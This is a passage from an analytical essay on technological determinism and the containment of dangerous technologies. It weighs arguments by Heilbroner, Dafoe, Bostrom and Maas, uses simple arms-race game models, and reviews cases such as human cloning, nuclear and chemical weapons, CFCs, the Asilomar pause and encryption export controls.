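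In Heilbroner's account, competition works through the market. Once owners adopted machines for profit, he wrote, technology spread in an "automatic" way, and laissez-faire governments did little to soften the effects. He therefore thought determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which people had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding it. That period would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this view, the fourth premise describes a stage of history that could end.

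The political scientist Allan Dafoe adds military competition to economic competition in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies can organize themselves and their technology in many ways, but those that become richer and stronger tend to outgrow or conquer the others, or the others copy them. Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose adopters of a technology and abstainers start out equal, and the adopters grow 1 percent a year faster. The adopters make up about 52 percent of the total after ten years, 73 percent after a century, and more than 99 percent after five centuries.

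For this reason Dafoe holds that determinism is more accurate at large scales and over long periods. A historian of one factory can be right that managers argued over several designs, any of which might have won, even though nearly every continent ended up with firearms, railways and electricity over the centuries. Determinism is therefore least reliable for a single country over the next ten years, the scale on which governments usually have to make decisions.

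*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture does not mention competition. It covers capabilities rather than particular technologies, and people can often reach one capability in several ways. A sociologist cited by Heilbroner counted 21 basically different means of flying. Bostrom expects people to reach even neglected capabilities eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

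The conjecture could still be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued, for example because of a permanent and effective ban.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs with AI and so has an interest in the answer, makes a much stronger claim. Its *The future of AI is already written* argues that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now, and that bans "only delay the inevitable". Its founders point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had intensive agriculture, bureaucratic states and monumental buildings after some 10,000 years of separation. These similarities are striking, but only the Spanish had steel swords and ocean-going ships.

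Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a position in between. New technologies are largely combinations of older ones, and a hundred components can form more than 75 million different sets of five. Inventors can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and technologies that gain an early lead tend to keep it. But most combinations may be useless, and researchers can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will probably appear eventually. This is easier to defend than Mechanize's claim because it can explain both why two men invented the telephone at about the same time and why typists still use QWERTY keyboards.

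### Is the advantage real?

A technology can give a real advantage that comes too late to reward the first mover. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military strength broadly but after a delay, partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. An army that bought electrical equipment early might therefore have gained less than a rival whose factories learned to use electricity well. Where advantages come this way, a state has good reason to build up its industry, and a rival's lead of a few months is little cause for panic.

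However, leaders act on the advantage they expect, and Walton (2019) observes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative. The first premise is therefore more accurate if it refers to what rivals believe. States may race to build a weapon that turns out to be useless, or overlook a useful one, as the Soviet censors did when they let Ufimtsev publish his work on radar.

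### A game between two states

A simple game shows how distrust can make both sides build something that neither wants the other to have. Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1. If only one state builds, it gains 4 and the other loses 8. If both build, neither this gain nor this loss applies. Each program also creates a danger, such as an accident, that lowers both states' payoffs by 1. The table shows the payoffs for the state choosing between the rows.

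| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0 | −9 |
| Build | 2 | −3 |

If the rival holds back, building is worth 4 − 1 − 1, or 2, which is better than 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 2, or −3, which is better than −9. Building is therefore best whatever the rival does. Both states build and each ends up with −3, although each would have had 0 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma can arise even if neither government is aggressive or badly informed. It also accounts for a rival's likelihood of deploying, which the earlier calculation about waiting took as given.

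Verification can change the outcome. Suppose each state promises to hold back unless it catches the other building, and inspectors have a probability v of discovering a secret program early enough for the other state to catch up. A state that cheats gets 2 if it escapes detection and −3 if it is caught, because its rival then builds too. Cheating is therefore worth 2(1 − v) − 3v, or 2 − 5v, which is negative once v is above 0.4. Inspectors who miss half of all secret programs could still be good enough. But discovering a program early enough is much less plausible for a weapon that a small laboratory can finish in a month than for one that needs a large enrichment plant and years of work.

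States also have less reason to build a weapon when it gives them a smaller advantage. If a state would gain less than 2 by building alone, it has no reason to build while its rival holds back. A state can reduce its rival's gain by making itself hard to hurt, for example by hiding its missiles in submarines. If a state would also lose less than 2 by going without the weapon when its rival builds, holding back is its best choice whatever the rival does.

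The effect of shared danger is less simple. Suppose the danger from each program lowers both states' payoffs by 4 instead of 1. Building alone is now worth −1, so each state would rather hold back if the other does. But if the rival builds, building is worth −9 and holding back −12. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too. Holding back is best whatever the rival does only if the danger from each program is above 7.

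The states must also agree about the danger. If one thinks the danger is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, the first will build. The second will expect this and build as well, though it would prefer that neither did.

More rivals make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a state will hold back only if it is at least 75 percent sure that nobody else is building, and each rival independently has a 95 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all the rivals hold back is about 77 percent with five of them, which is enough for the state to hold back too, but it falls to about 74 percent with six, so the state builds.

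Where both outcomes are stable, believing that proliferation is inevitable can help cause it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. A president who is certain that the other side will build a technology has a strong reason to start first, and the other side will then see its distrust as justified. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. Voters who think nobody can prevent a technology are unlikely to demand a say over it.

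### Do those who abstain lose?

There is some evidence that competition makes countries adopt technology. In research by the political scientist Helen Milner, changes in international competition came before changes in technology adoption and appeared to cause them, and governments promoted new technology partly because they worried about their rivals. This supports the third premise as a general tendency, but it does not show that a country must adopt each particular technology or be defeated.

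States can often forgo a specific weapon without being conquered. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. Few of those states have been conquered since. Some have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and others have no enemy that a bomb would deter. Doing without steel or electricity would be far more dangerous for a country, because nearly everything else it makes depends on them.

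The fourth premise, that no authority stands above the rivals, has been true of the world as a whole so far. But *The Evolution of War* (Morris, 2012) argues that over the long run, larger societies absorbed the groups that lost wars, and their governments then kept the peace among them. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* similarly argues, against Mechanize, that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but its capacity to act together could change.

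Determinists can answer that war created most of these authorities, so competition still drove the outcome, and that some wars broke large societies up again. They can also say that a world government is unlikely to appear before the next dangerous technology, which is a reasonable prediction for the coming decades. But the argument that competition will "eventually" lead someone to build a technology holds only if competition lasts until then. Over many centuries, assuming that no common authority will emerge is hardly safer than assuming that a given technology will never be invented.

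Even if all four premises are true, they are stronger evidence that someone will build a technology than that it will spread. An advantage shrinks when others share it, so whoever has a decisive weapon has a strong reason to keep it from everyone else. The two superpowers were rivals, but both worked to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Whether a technology spreads depends more on the other incentives Suleyman describes, especially profit and open research, and on whether the technology has a chokepoint.

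### The argument from contingency

Maas thinks that determinists reach their conclusion partly by ignoring evidence. In *No True Scotland*, he points to societies that met their needs in unexpected ways. Pacific islanders used stick charts to navigate, and Cahokia, a Native American city near modern St. Louis, ran a complex society without writing. Determinists often reply that such societies were not real technological civilizations. Maas considers monuments, lasting art, the welfare of the people, resilience, and contribution to the Industrial Revolution as ways of drawing that line, and finds that none of them works. He also argues that the claim that all technological societies developed certain technologies is circular if a society counts as technological only when it developed them. He would therefore accept premodern cases of both convergence and divergence as evidence, weighing each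 on its own terms.

Heilbroner gave a better reply in a later essay that Maas quotes, arguing that technical change before capitalism seems more contingent because no "economic force field" was guiding it. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or culture caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier choices mattered to it.

That objection works well against the idea of a fixed sequence of inventions, but less well against Dafoe, who expects variety wherever competition is mild. The most useful cases for testing his view would be societies that kept an unusual technology for centuries while surrounded by strong enemies. Maas does name peoples without central bureaucracies who held out beside empires or outlasted them, which suggests that more than one set of tools could survive serious competition.

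More recent cases are harder to interpret because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need further study. He warns that people tend to explain such cases away by assuming that the technology would never have worked and that states would have raced for it if it had. If determinists assume this every time, they cannot count any case of restraint as evidence against inevitability.

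But sometimes the assumption is right. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early 20th century to culture, saying American buyers thought gasoline cars more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that the real problem was the battery, and replies that average battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The battery is the more convincing explanation of why buyers in 1920 chose gasoline, though companies might have improved batteries sooner if millions of drivers had been paying for them.

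Social constructivists, who study how groups settle on a design, object that determinists assume everyone agrees on what "better" means. Early cyclists disagreed, so no single design was best for all of them. Heilbroner himself mentions that manufacturers in France and England introduced interchangeable parts first, but the system took root in America, where labor was expensive, guilds were absent and the government supported it. A determinist can reply that factories all over the world now use interchangeable parts, so these local conditions affected only when and where the system first took hold. That reply works when competition supplies a common measure, such as the price of a rifle or the outcome of a battle, but less well when technologies compete mainly for people's approval.

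### "If technological development continues"

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that a devastating capability will arrive if technological development continues and civilization stays in its semi-anarchic default condition. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that "technological development continues" is ambiguous. It could mean only that people go on inventing things, or that they do so without any direction. In the first case, they might deliberately avoid devastating capabilities, so the conclusion would not follow. In the second, the hypothesis assumes part of what it is meant to show. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, which researchers could use to find the dangerous branches and avoid them.

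Bostrom has a fairly strong reply. Keeping every laboratory in the world off a dangerous branch forever would require an authority able to enforce the decision, and a world with such an authority would already have left the semi-anarchic condition, so the hypothesis allows for Ćirković's remedy. The objection is still useful against people who quote the first half of the hypothesis as a forecast. The map also has a practical problem, because it would show an aggressive state where to look for dangerous technologies.

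### Can "eventually" be wrong?

A prediction that a technology will be built can't be proved wrong unless it includes a date. If nobody has built a weapon after a hundred years, a determinist can still say that someone eventually will. In a reply to Mechanize, the Cosmos Institute calls the company's belief in inevitability "more akin to faith than law" and says that people have steered technology before.

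Determinists can meet this objection by giving a rate. Suppose they claim that once a dangerous technology is feasible, there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone will build it. Half of such technologies should then exist within about 34 years, and only 36 percent should remain unbuilt after 50. If historians found ten that had been feasible for 50 years but never built, they would have strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of that would be about 1 in 25,000 if the claim were true. If the claimed rate is instead 0.1 percent a year, about 95 percent should remain unbuilt after 50 years. The historical record could hardly refute that claim, but a government that accepted it could still expect a ban to last more than 50 years.

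Any such test would need a list of technologies that people judged feasible at the time. Without one, determinists could exclude unbuilt technologies as impossible, and their critics could include ones that were never feasible.

### Invented, widely held or used

People who say that a technology is inevitable may mean that someone will invent it, that many people will have it, or that someone will use it. Bostrom's conjecture is only about invention. He says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. Physicists invented nuclear weapons more than 80 years ago, yet only nine states have them and nobody has used one in war since August 1945.

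The claims that a weapon will be invented, that it will spread and that it will be used each need separate evidence. A weapon might be certain to be invented, have an even chance of spreading widely, and have a 20 percent chance of being used if it does spread. The chance that it both spreads and is used would then be 10 percent. Competition can also have different effects at different stages. A state has a reason to acquire a weapon that deters attack, but the same threat of retaliation gives it a reason never to fire first.

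The distinction matters least for self-spreading technologies. A mirror bacterium that thrived outdoors could spread and do harm even if nobody else learned to make it and nobody decided to use it.

Mechanize's phrase "only delay the inevitable" understates the value of delay. Medicine only delays death, and people still value it. People who live out their lives before a dangerous weapon appears are never exposed to it. Delay may also give people time to find a defense or to change the conditions that make rivals build. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that states will agree on inspections that would prevent cheating, a 30-year delay gives them a 45 percent chance of agreeing before the weapon exists. Delay can also affect who gets a technology first, a question that worried Szilard in 1939 and that Bostrom's conjecture leaves open.

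Delay can also backfire. Maas acknowledges the fear that careful developers who hold back will leave the field to less scrupulous ones. If the most careful laboratory stops for five years and its rivals do not, a less careful one may develop the technology almost as soon. But a country with a five-year lead can safely wait three years, provided it knows how large its lead is.

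## Which technologies have been contained, and how?

Suleyman bases his pessimism about containment mostly on history. *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, describes a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology, from the plow to the airplane, becomes cheaper and simpler and then spreads nearly everywhere. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Suleyman counts 24 general-purpose technologies that have spread around the world and thinks a 25th is on its way. He regards nuclear weapons as the only case of successful containment, and a partial one, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. His examples of failed containment include Queen Elizabeth I's attempt to hold back knitting machines and the Ottoman ban on the printing press.

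The 24 technologies are poor evidence for the claim. Economists call a technology general-purpose only after many industries have adopted it, so a technology that governments had contained could not be on the list. The Ottoman example is doubtful too. Sandberg finds little evidence that the empire banned printing altogether, and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain why the empire seemed backward.

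The claim also depends on what counts as one technology. Industrial chemistry spread to every rich country, but nerve gas did not become an ordinary weapon. Suleyman may be right about foundational technologies and wrong about particular devices, which are what governments usually try to contain. He writes that there is "nothing I want more than to be proven wrong here". Mitcham and Fuchs observe in their review that about three quarters of his book argues that containment is "not possible", but the book ends with a ten-step plan for achieving it.

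A fair test of the claim must distinguish four outcomes: nobody builds the technology, a few actors build it and keep it from others, many actors have it but rarely use it, or people use it widely and then give it up.

### Never built: human cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Scientists replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an udder cell, and needed 277 such eggs to get one lamb. Most countries soon condemned or banned cloning human babies. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it is not binding, and the United States has never passed a federal ban.

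Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. The technical obstacles have shrunk since then. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos to extract stem cells from them. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported that they had placed 79 cloned monkey embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and obtained two healthy macaques. At the same rate, one cloned child would take about 40 embryos and ten women, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant.

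Sandberg thinks the restriction on human cloning has succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants the technology. Infertile couples have other ways to become parents. Pet owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, so a few people do want copies, but a doctor who tried to clone a child would risk a career and perhaps prison to serve a small market.

Stem cell research uses some of the same techniques as human cloning, but far more people want the results. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private donors and several states paid for the work instead, and it continues in the United States and elsewhere. This suggests that the ban on human cloning has never had to withstand much pressure, although the comparison is imperfect because the cloning ban often threatened punishment, while the stem cell restriction mostly withheld money.

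### Held by few: nuclear weapons

Efforts to contain nuclear weapons have been under much more pressure. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by 1964. By the end of 1964, five countries had tested a bomb. In 2026, nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

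If Maas's range of 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs is right, 71 to 76 percent of the countries involved have no bomb today. That somewhat overstates the success, because his range includes countries that only considered a program and so had little to give up. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and it remains the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it had made itself.

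Governments have been less successful at limiting the size of the arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The total fell slightly during 2025 because it includes retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement, but the number of usable warheads, those in military stockpiles, grew by about 130 to some 9,745. Of these, 4,012 were deployed.

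The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than the law to stop proliferation. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to drop their weapons programs.

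Inspectors have missed at least one large program. Iraq was a member of the treaty when it secretly built calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with powerful magnets. The United States had used the same method for the Hiroshima bomb and had published most of the details by 1956. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1979 and asked detailed questions about a large magnet. Gsponer, a physicist there, guessed the reason and tried without success to interest disarmament experts. Inspectors found the calutrons after the 1991 Gulf War, and Western intelligence agencies said the discovery surprised them.

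Gsponer doubts that the agencies were surprised and believes that Western governments found the program politically useful, but he has no direct proof. Even if he is right, the treaty's inspectors did not know about the calutrons, mainly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs the inspectors, introduced an agreement that lets them look beyond declared sites, though each country decides whether to sign it.

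The nuclear arms treaties were in poor condition by late 2026. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. A four-week conference to review the NPT ended without agreement on May 22, as had those in 2015 and 2022. The members last adopted a final document in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. By the last day, negotiators had removed the draft's criticism of Iran's compliance, its concern about North Korea and its call for a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Six months later, members were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Khotcholava, *The fault lines that persist six months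 on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026).

A failed review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not change any state's legal obligations, and no new state acquired the bomb after the conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. The greater danger is that members stop expecting one another to go without nuclear weapons.

### Widely held but little used: chemical weapons

The German army released chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915. By the end of the First World War, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers, only around 1 percent of the war's military deaths. Soldiers soon had masks, and the wind could blow the gas back toward the army that had released it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical weapons but not making or storing them. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks, but none used gas on European battlefields,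 partly because they feared retaliation. Japan did use gas in China, where it did not fear retaliation.

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops through much of the 1980s, and in March 1988 its forces killed as many as 5,000 people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iraq faced almost no punishment at the time. In the late 1980s the head of the CIA said that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons.

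The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use. An international organization, the OPCW, sends inspectors to military sites and ordinary chemical factories. Eight members declared stocks totaling 72,304 metric tons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, and inspectors confirmed that the entire declared stockpile had been destroyed. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed.

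Inspectors can count only the chemical weapons that governments declare or that the inspectors find themselves. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of an American attack, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemical agents and ingredients. Investigators later concluded that its air force had attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian agents used another nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

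Sandberg considers the enforcement fairly effective and notes that chemical weapons could be much more widespread than they are. Low demand is a good alternative explanation for why the major powers agreed to give them up, since explosives kill soldiers more reliably. But it doesn't fit Syria, whose government found gas useful against people without masks. Syria gave up most of its stock under threat of force, and the treaty gave inspectors a legal right to keep asking about the rest.

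### Widely used, then withdrawn: CFCs

In the late 1980s, chemical companies made about a million tons of CFCs a year for refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. At first, the Montreal Protocol required members only to halve their production and use by the end of the 1990s. Governments then tightened it several times, requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

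The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost most of its market. From 1990 rich members also paid poorer ones to convert their factories, and eventually every country joined. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted strict limits. In 1988, while developing substitutes it hoped to sell, it promised to stop making the gases.

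*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Stephen Montzka and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent, since 2012, although countries had declared almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. No station was well placed to find the source of the rest. The Chinese government increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

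People broke the treaty for about five years before anyone publicly reported it. The 13,000 tons of emissions were only slightly more than 1 percent of the million tons that companies had once made openly each year, though production was probably higher than emissions because foam releases its gas slowly. The violators hid their factories from inspectors, but their gas was detectable in the atmosphere, and most other banned goods leave no such evidence.

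A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 the treaty's members also agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators.

### A pause that held and a control that failed

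Restraint can also be temporary. In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and others publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). No one had been harmed, and Berg later recalled that nobody had data showing whether the work was dangerous or safe. As far as anyone can tell, every laboratory complied.

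In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met for three days at the Asilomar conference center in California, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. They agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, develop safer bacteria to work with, and keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from disease-causing organisms. American officials based their regulations on these recommendations, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 engineered bacteria were making human insulin for American patients.

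Critics have suggested that the scientists acted early to avoid stricter rules from outside. The organizers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, objected that they had defined the matter as a technical problem that needed "a technical fix".

The pause was unusually easy to keep. It lasted only months, no company was yet selling products made with the technique, and the scientists in the few laboratories that could do the work knew one another and relied on the same funders. They lost little by waiting and learned something, so the option value of waiting was high. But scientists who will postpone an experiment until next year may not be willing to give it up permanently.

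The American government had a much harder task in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. It classed encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export only programs with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student used about 120 computers for eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of a Netscape browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, would have taken him about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

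In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP for free, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and foreign readers could scan back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000.

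Sandberg attributes the failure to the ease of copying computer code and the growth of trade over the internet. For several years, though, the policy left many people outside the United States with weaker browser encryption than Americans had. Many websites still supported the weak export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Three collections of cases

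These six cases are well known, partly because writers keep choosing them. Three collections cover a wider range of cases. The largest is Maas's list of about 160 candidates, some of which he groups by cause in his Verfassungsblog essay. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Soviet officials canceled an early plan for a national computer network.

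Many of the cases on Maas's list are evidence against a fixed timetable of invention, but not evidence of containment. Weavers worked for about 5,000 years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but if nobody had thought of it earlier, the delay wasn't a decision to reject it. The sawmill investors did hold back, but because they were mistaken about the law.

The list also omits an unknown number of real cases. Maas could include only publicly documented ones, and officials who drop an idea early may leave only a memo in a closed archive. Suppose governments seriously considered 200 weapons, built 100 and abandoned the rest. If usable records survive for 95 of the weapons they built but only 20 of those they abandoned, a historian will find that governments built 95 out of 115, or 83 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent.

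AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. For the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers look for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching what others have written. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases the researchers had investigated by October 2023.

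| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries and global organizations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the Covid pandemic |

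These estimates are very rough, and the one for geoengineering concerns benefits that nobody could have received yet. Still, they are good evidence that people sometimes turn down valuable technologies. They also suggest that restraint can be a mistake, since in two of the three cases it may have led to many deaths. The researchers looked for successful resistance, however, so their cases show that it happens but not how often. Their list of plausible cases they have not investigated includes CFCs, zeppelins and human genetic engineering.

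In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reaches the opposite conclusion, that prohibitions only postpone technologies and that the postponements are getting shorter. He looked for every official ban on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the last 1,000 years, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, including bans on guns in Japan and on large sailing ships in China, but later bans were much shorter.

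Kelly's chart of these durations covers only bans that have ended. Such a chart leaves out every ban still in force, including those on chemical weapons and human cloning, and it would make recent bans look short even if nothing had changed. Suppose every ban in history has had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, so that bans last about 100 years on average. Nearly all the bans that began 500 years ago have ended, after an average of 97 years. Only 18 percent of those that began 20 years ago have ended, and these lasted about 10 years on average, because none could have lasted more than 20. The chart would show the average falling from 97 years to 10.

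The older cases are uncertain in other ways. Kelly says Japan's ban on guns lasted a century, while Maas says it lasted 250 years. Sandberg considers the content, length and effect of China's shipping restrictions highly debatable, since officials aimed them partly at pirates and rebels and changed them repeatedly. A trend based on 40 bans is fragile if two researchers can disagree by 150 years about one of them.

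Kelly's point that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another is stronger. It is true of most national bans on goods that people want, and it helps explain why the most successful efforts in this section were international. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, by a writer who has investigated some of the AI Impacts cases, adds that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Few countries have the wealth, skills and legal stability to invent at the frontier, but many can copy a design that already works. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because a country that knows the bomb works still has to obtain the uranium.

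### What the successes have in common

| Case | Chokepoint | Are violations visible? | Substitutes | Private benefit of breaking the rule | Actors who had to cooperate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cloning | Partial: skilled staff, eggs and surrogates | Not unless someone announces a birth | Other fertility treatments | Low | Many clinics, few of them able | No confirmed birth |
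| Nuclear weapons | Strong: fissile material | Tests are, secret plants may not be | For some, a powerful ally | High for threatened states | A few dozen capable states | Nine holders |
| Chemical weapons | Weak: ingredients have ordinary uses | Use often is, small stocks are not | Explosives | Low for most armies | Nearly all states | Declared stocks gone, occasional use |
| CFCs | Strong: few large producers | Yes, after some years | Other gases | Low once substitutes were cheap | A few dozen companies, all states | Nearly all production ended |
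| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Partial: skills and research grants | Mostly, because scientists publish | Other experiments | Low for a few months | A small number of laboratories | Pause held, then rules |
| Strong encryption | None after publication | Rarely | None that buyers trusted | High | Millions of users and programmers | Control failed |

The pattern that best fits the six results is that containment worked where few people gained much by breaking the rule, or where someone controlled a chokepoint. Neither was true of encryption. No single factor explains all six results equally well. A strong chokepoint helped with nuclear weapons and CFCs, but states have largely given up chemical weapons without one. The availability of substitutes explains the results better, though an ally's promise of protection is a doubtful substitute for a bomb. Visibility does not explain why the results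 for human cloning and encryption differed, because a secret attempt to clone a person would be about as hard to detect as the export of a program on a disk.

Some of Sandberg's other examples fit the same pattern. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them in battle, and few armies have shown interest since. Many Americans wanted to gamble online, but a 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing the payments, which kept the market small without ending it. Recreational drugs are in high demand and have many small producers, and decades of enforcement have not stopped their spread. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body both decides on the ban and enforces it. He adds that none of the bans he reviewed was fully effective.

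This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sandberg drew his conclusions partly from the same cases. With only six cases, an irrelevant factor could also fit by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 irrelevant factors, each equally likely to be present or absent in any case. Each has a 1 in 64 chance of being present in all five successes and absent from the failure, so the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 27 percent.

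Rules that combine two factors are even easier to fit. A rule that containment works if either of two irrelevant factors is present has about a 6 percent chance of matching all six results. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, so about 11 of these rules should match by luck. The rule about low benefits and chokepoints has a plausible explanation, which a random pair would not, but the table alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

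The ratings also benefit from hindsight. Companies developed substitutes for CFCs largely because they expected governments to restrict the gases. In the early 1980s manufacturers were still saying they had no adequate replacements, so anyone filling in the table then would probably have rated CFCs as hard to contain.

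## Do some economic and political systems contain technology better?

How well people contain a technology may depend on their society as well as the technology. Pessimists make a strong claim, that no economic or political system can contain a technology, and a weaker one, that no system can do so alone while others compete with it.

Austria is a counterexample to the strong claim. It had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in a referendum in November 1978. The plant never opened, and Austria still produces no nuclear power. But its neighbors kept running reactors, and fallout from Chernobyl reached Austria in 1986.

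The weaker claim is therefore partly right. A country can often refuse a technology on its own, but it usually can't protect itself from other countries' use of it. Refusing nuclear power spared Austria the cost of guarding its own spent fuel, but refusing gene drives would do little to protect it from one released in a neighbouring country.

### Command economies

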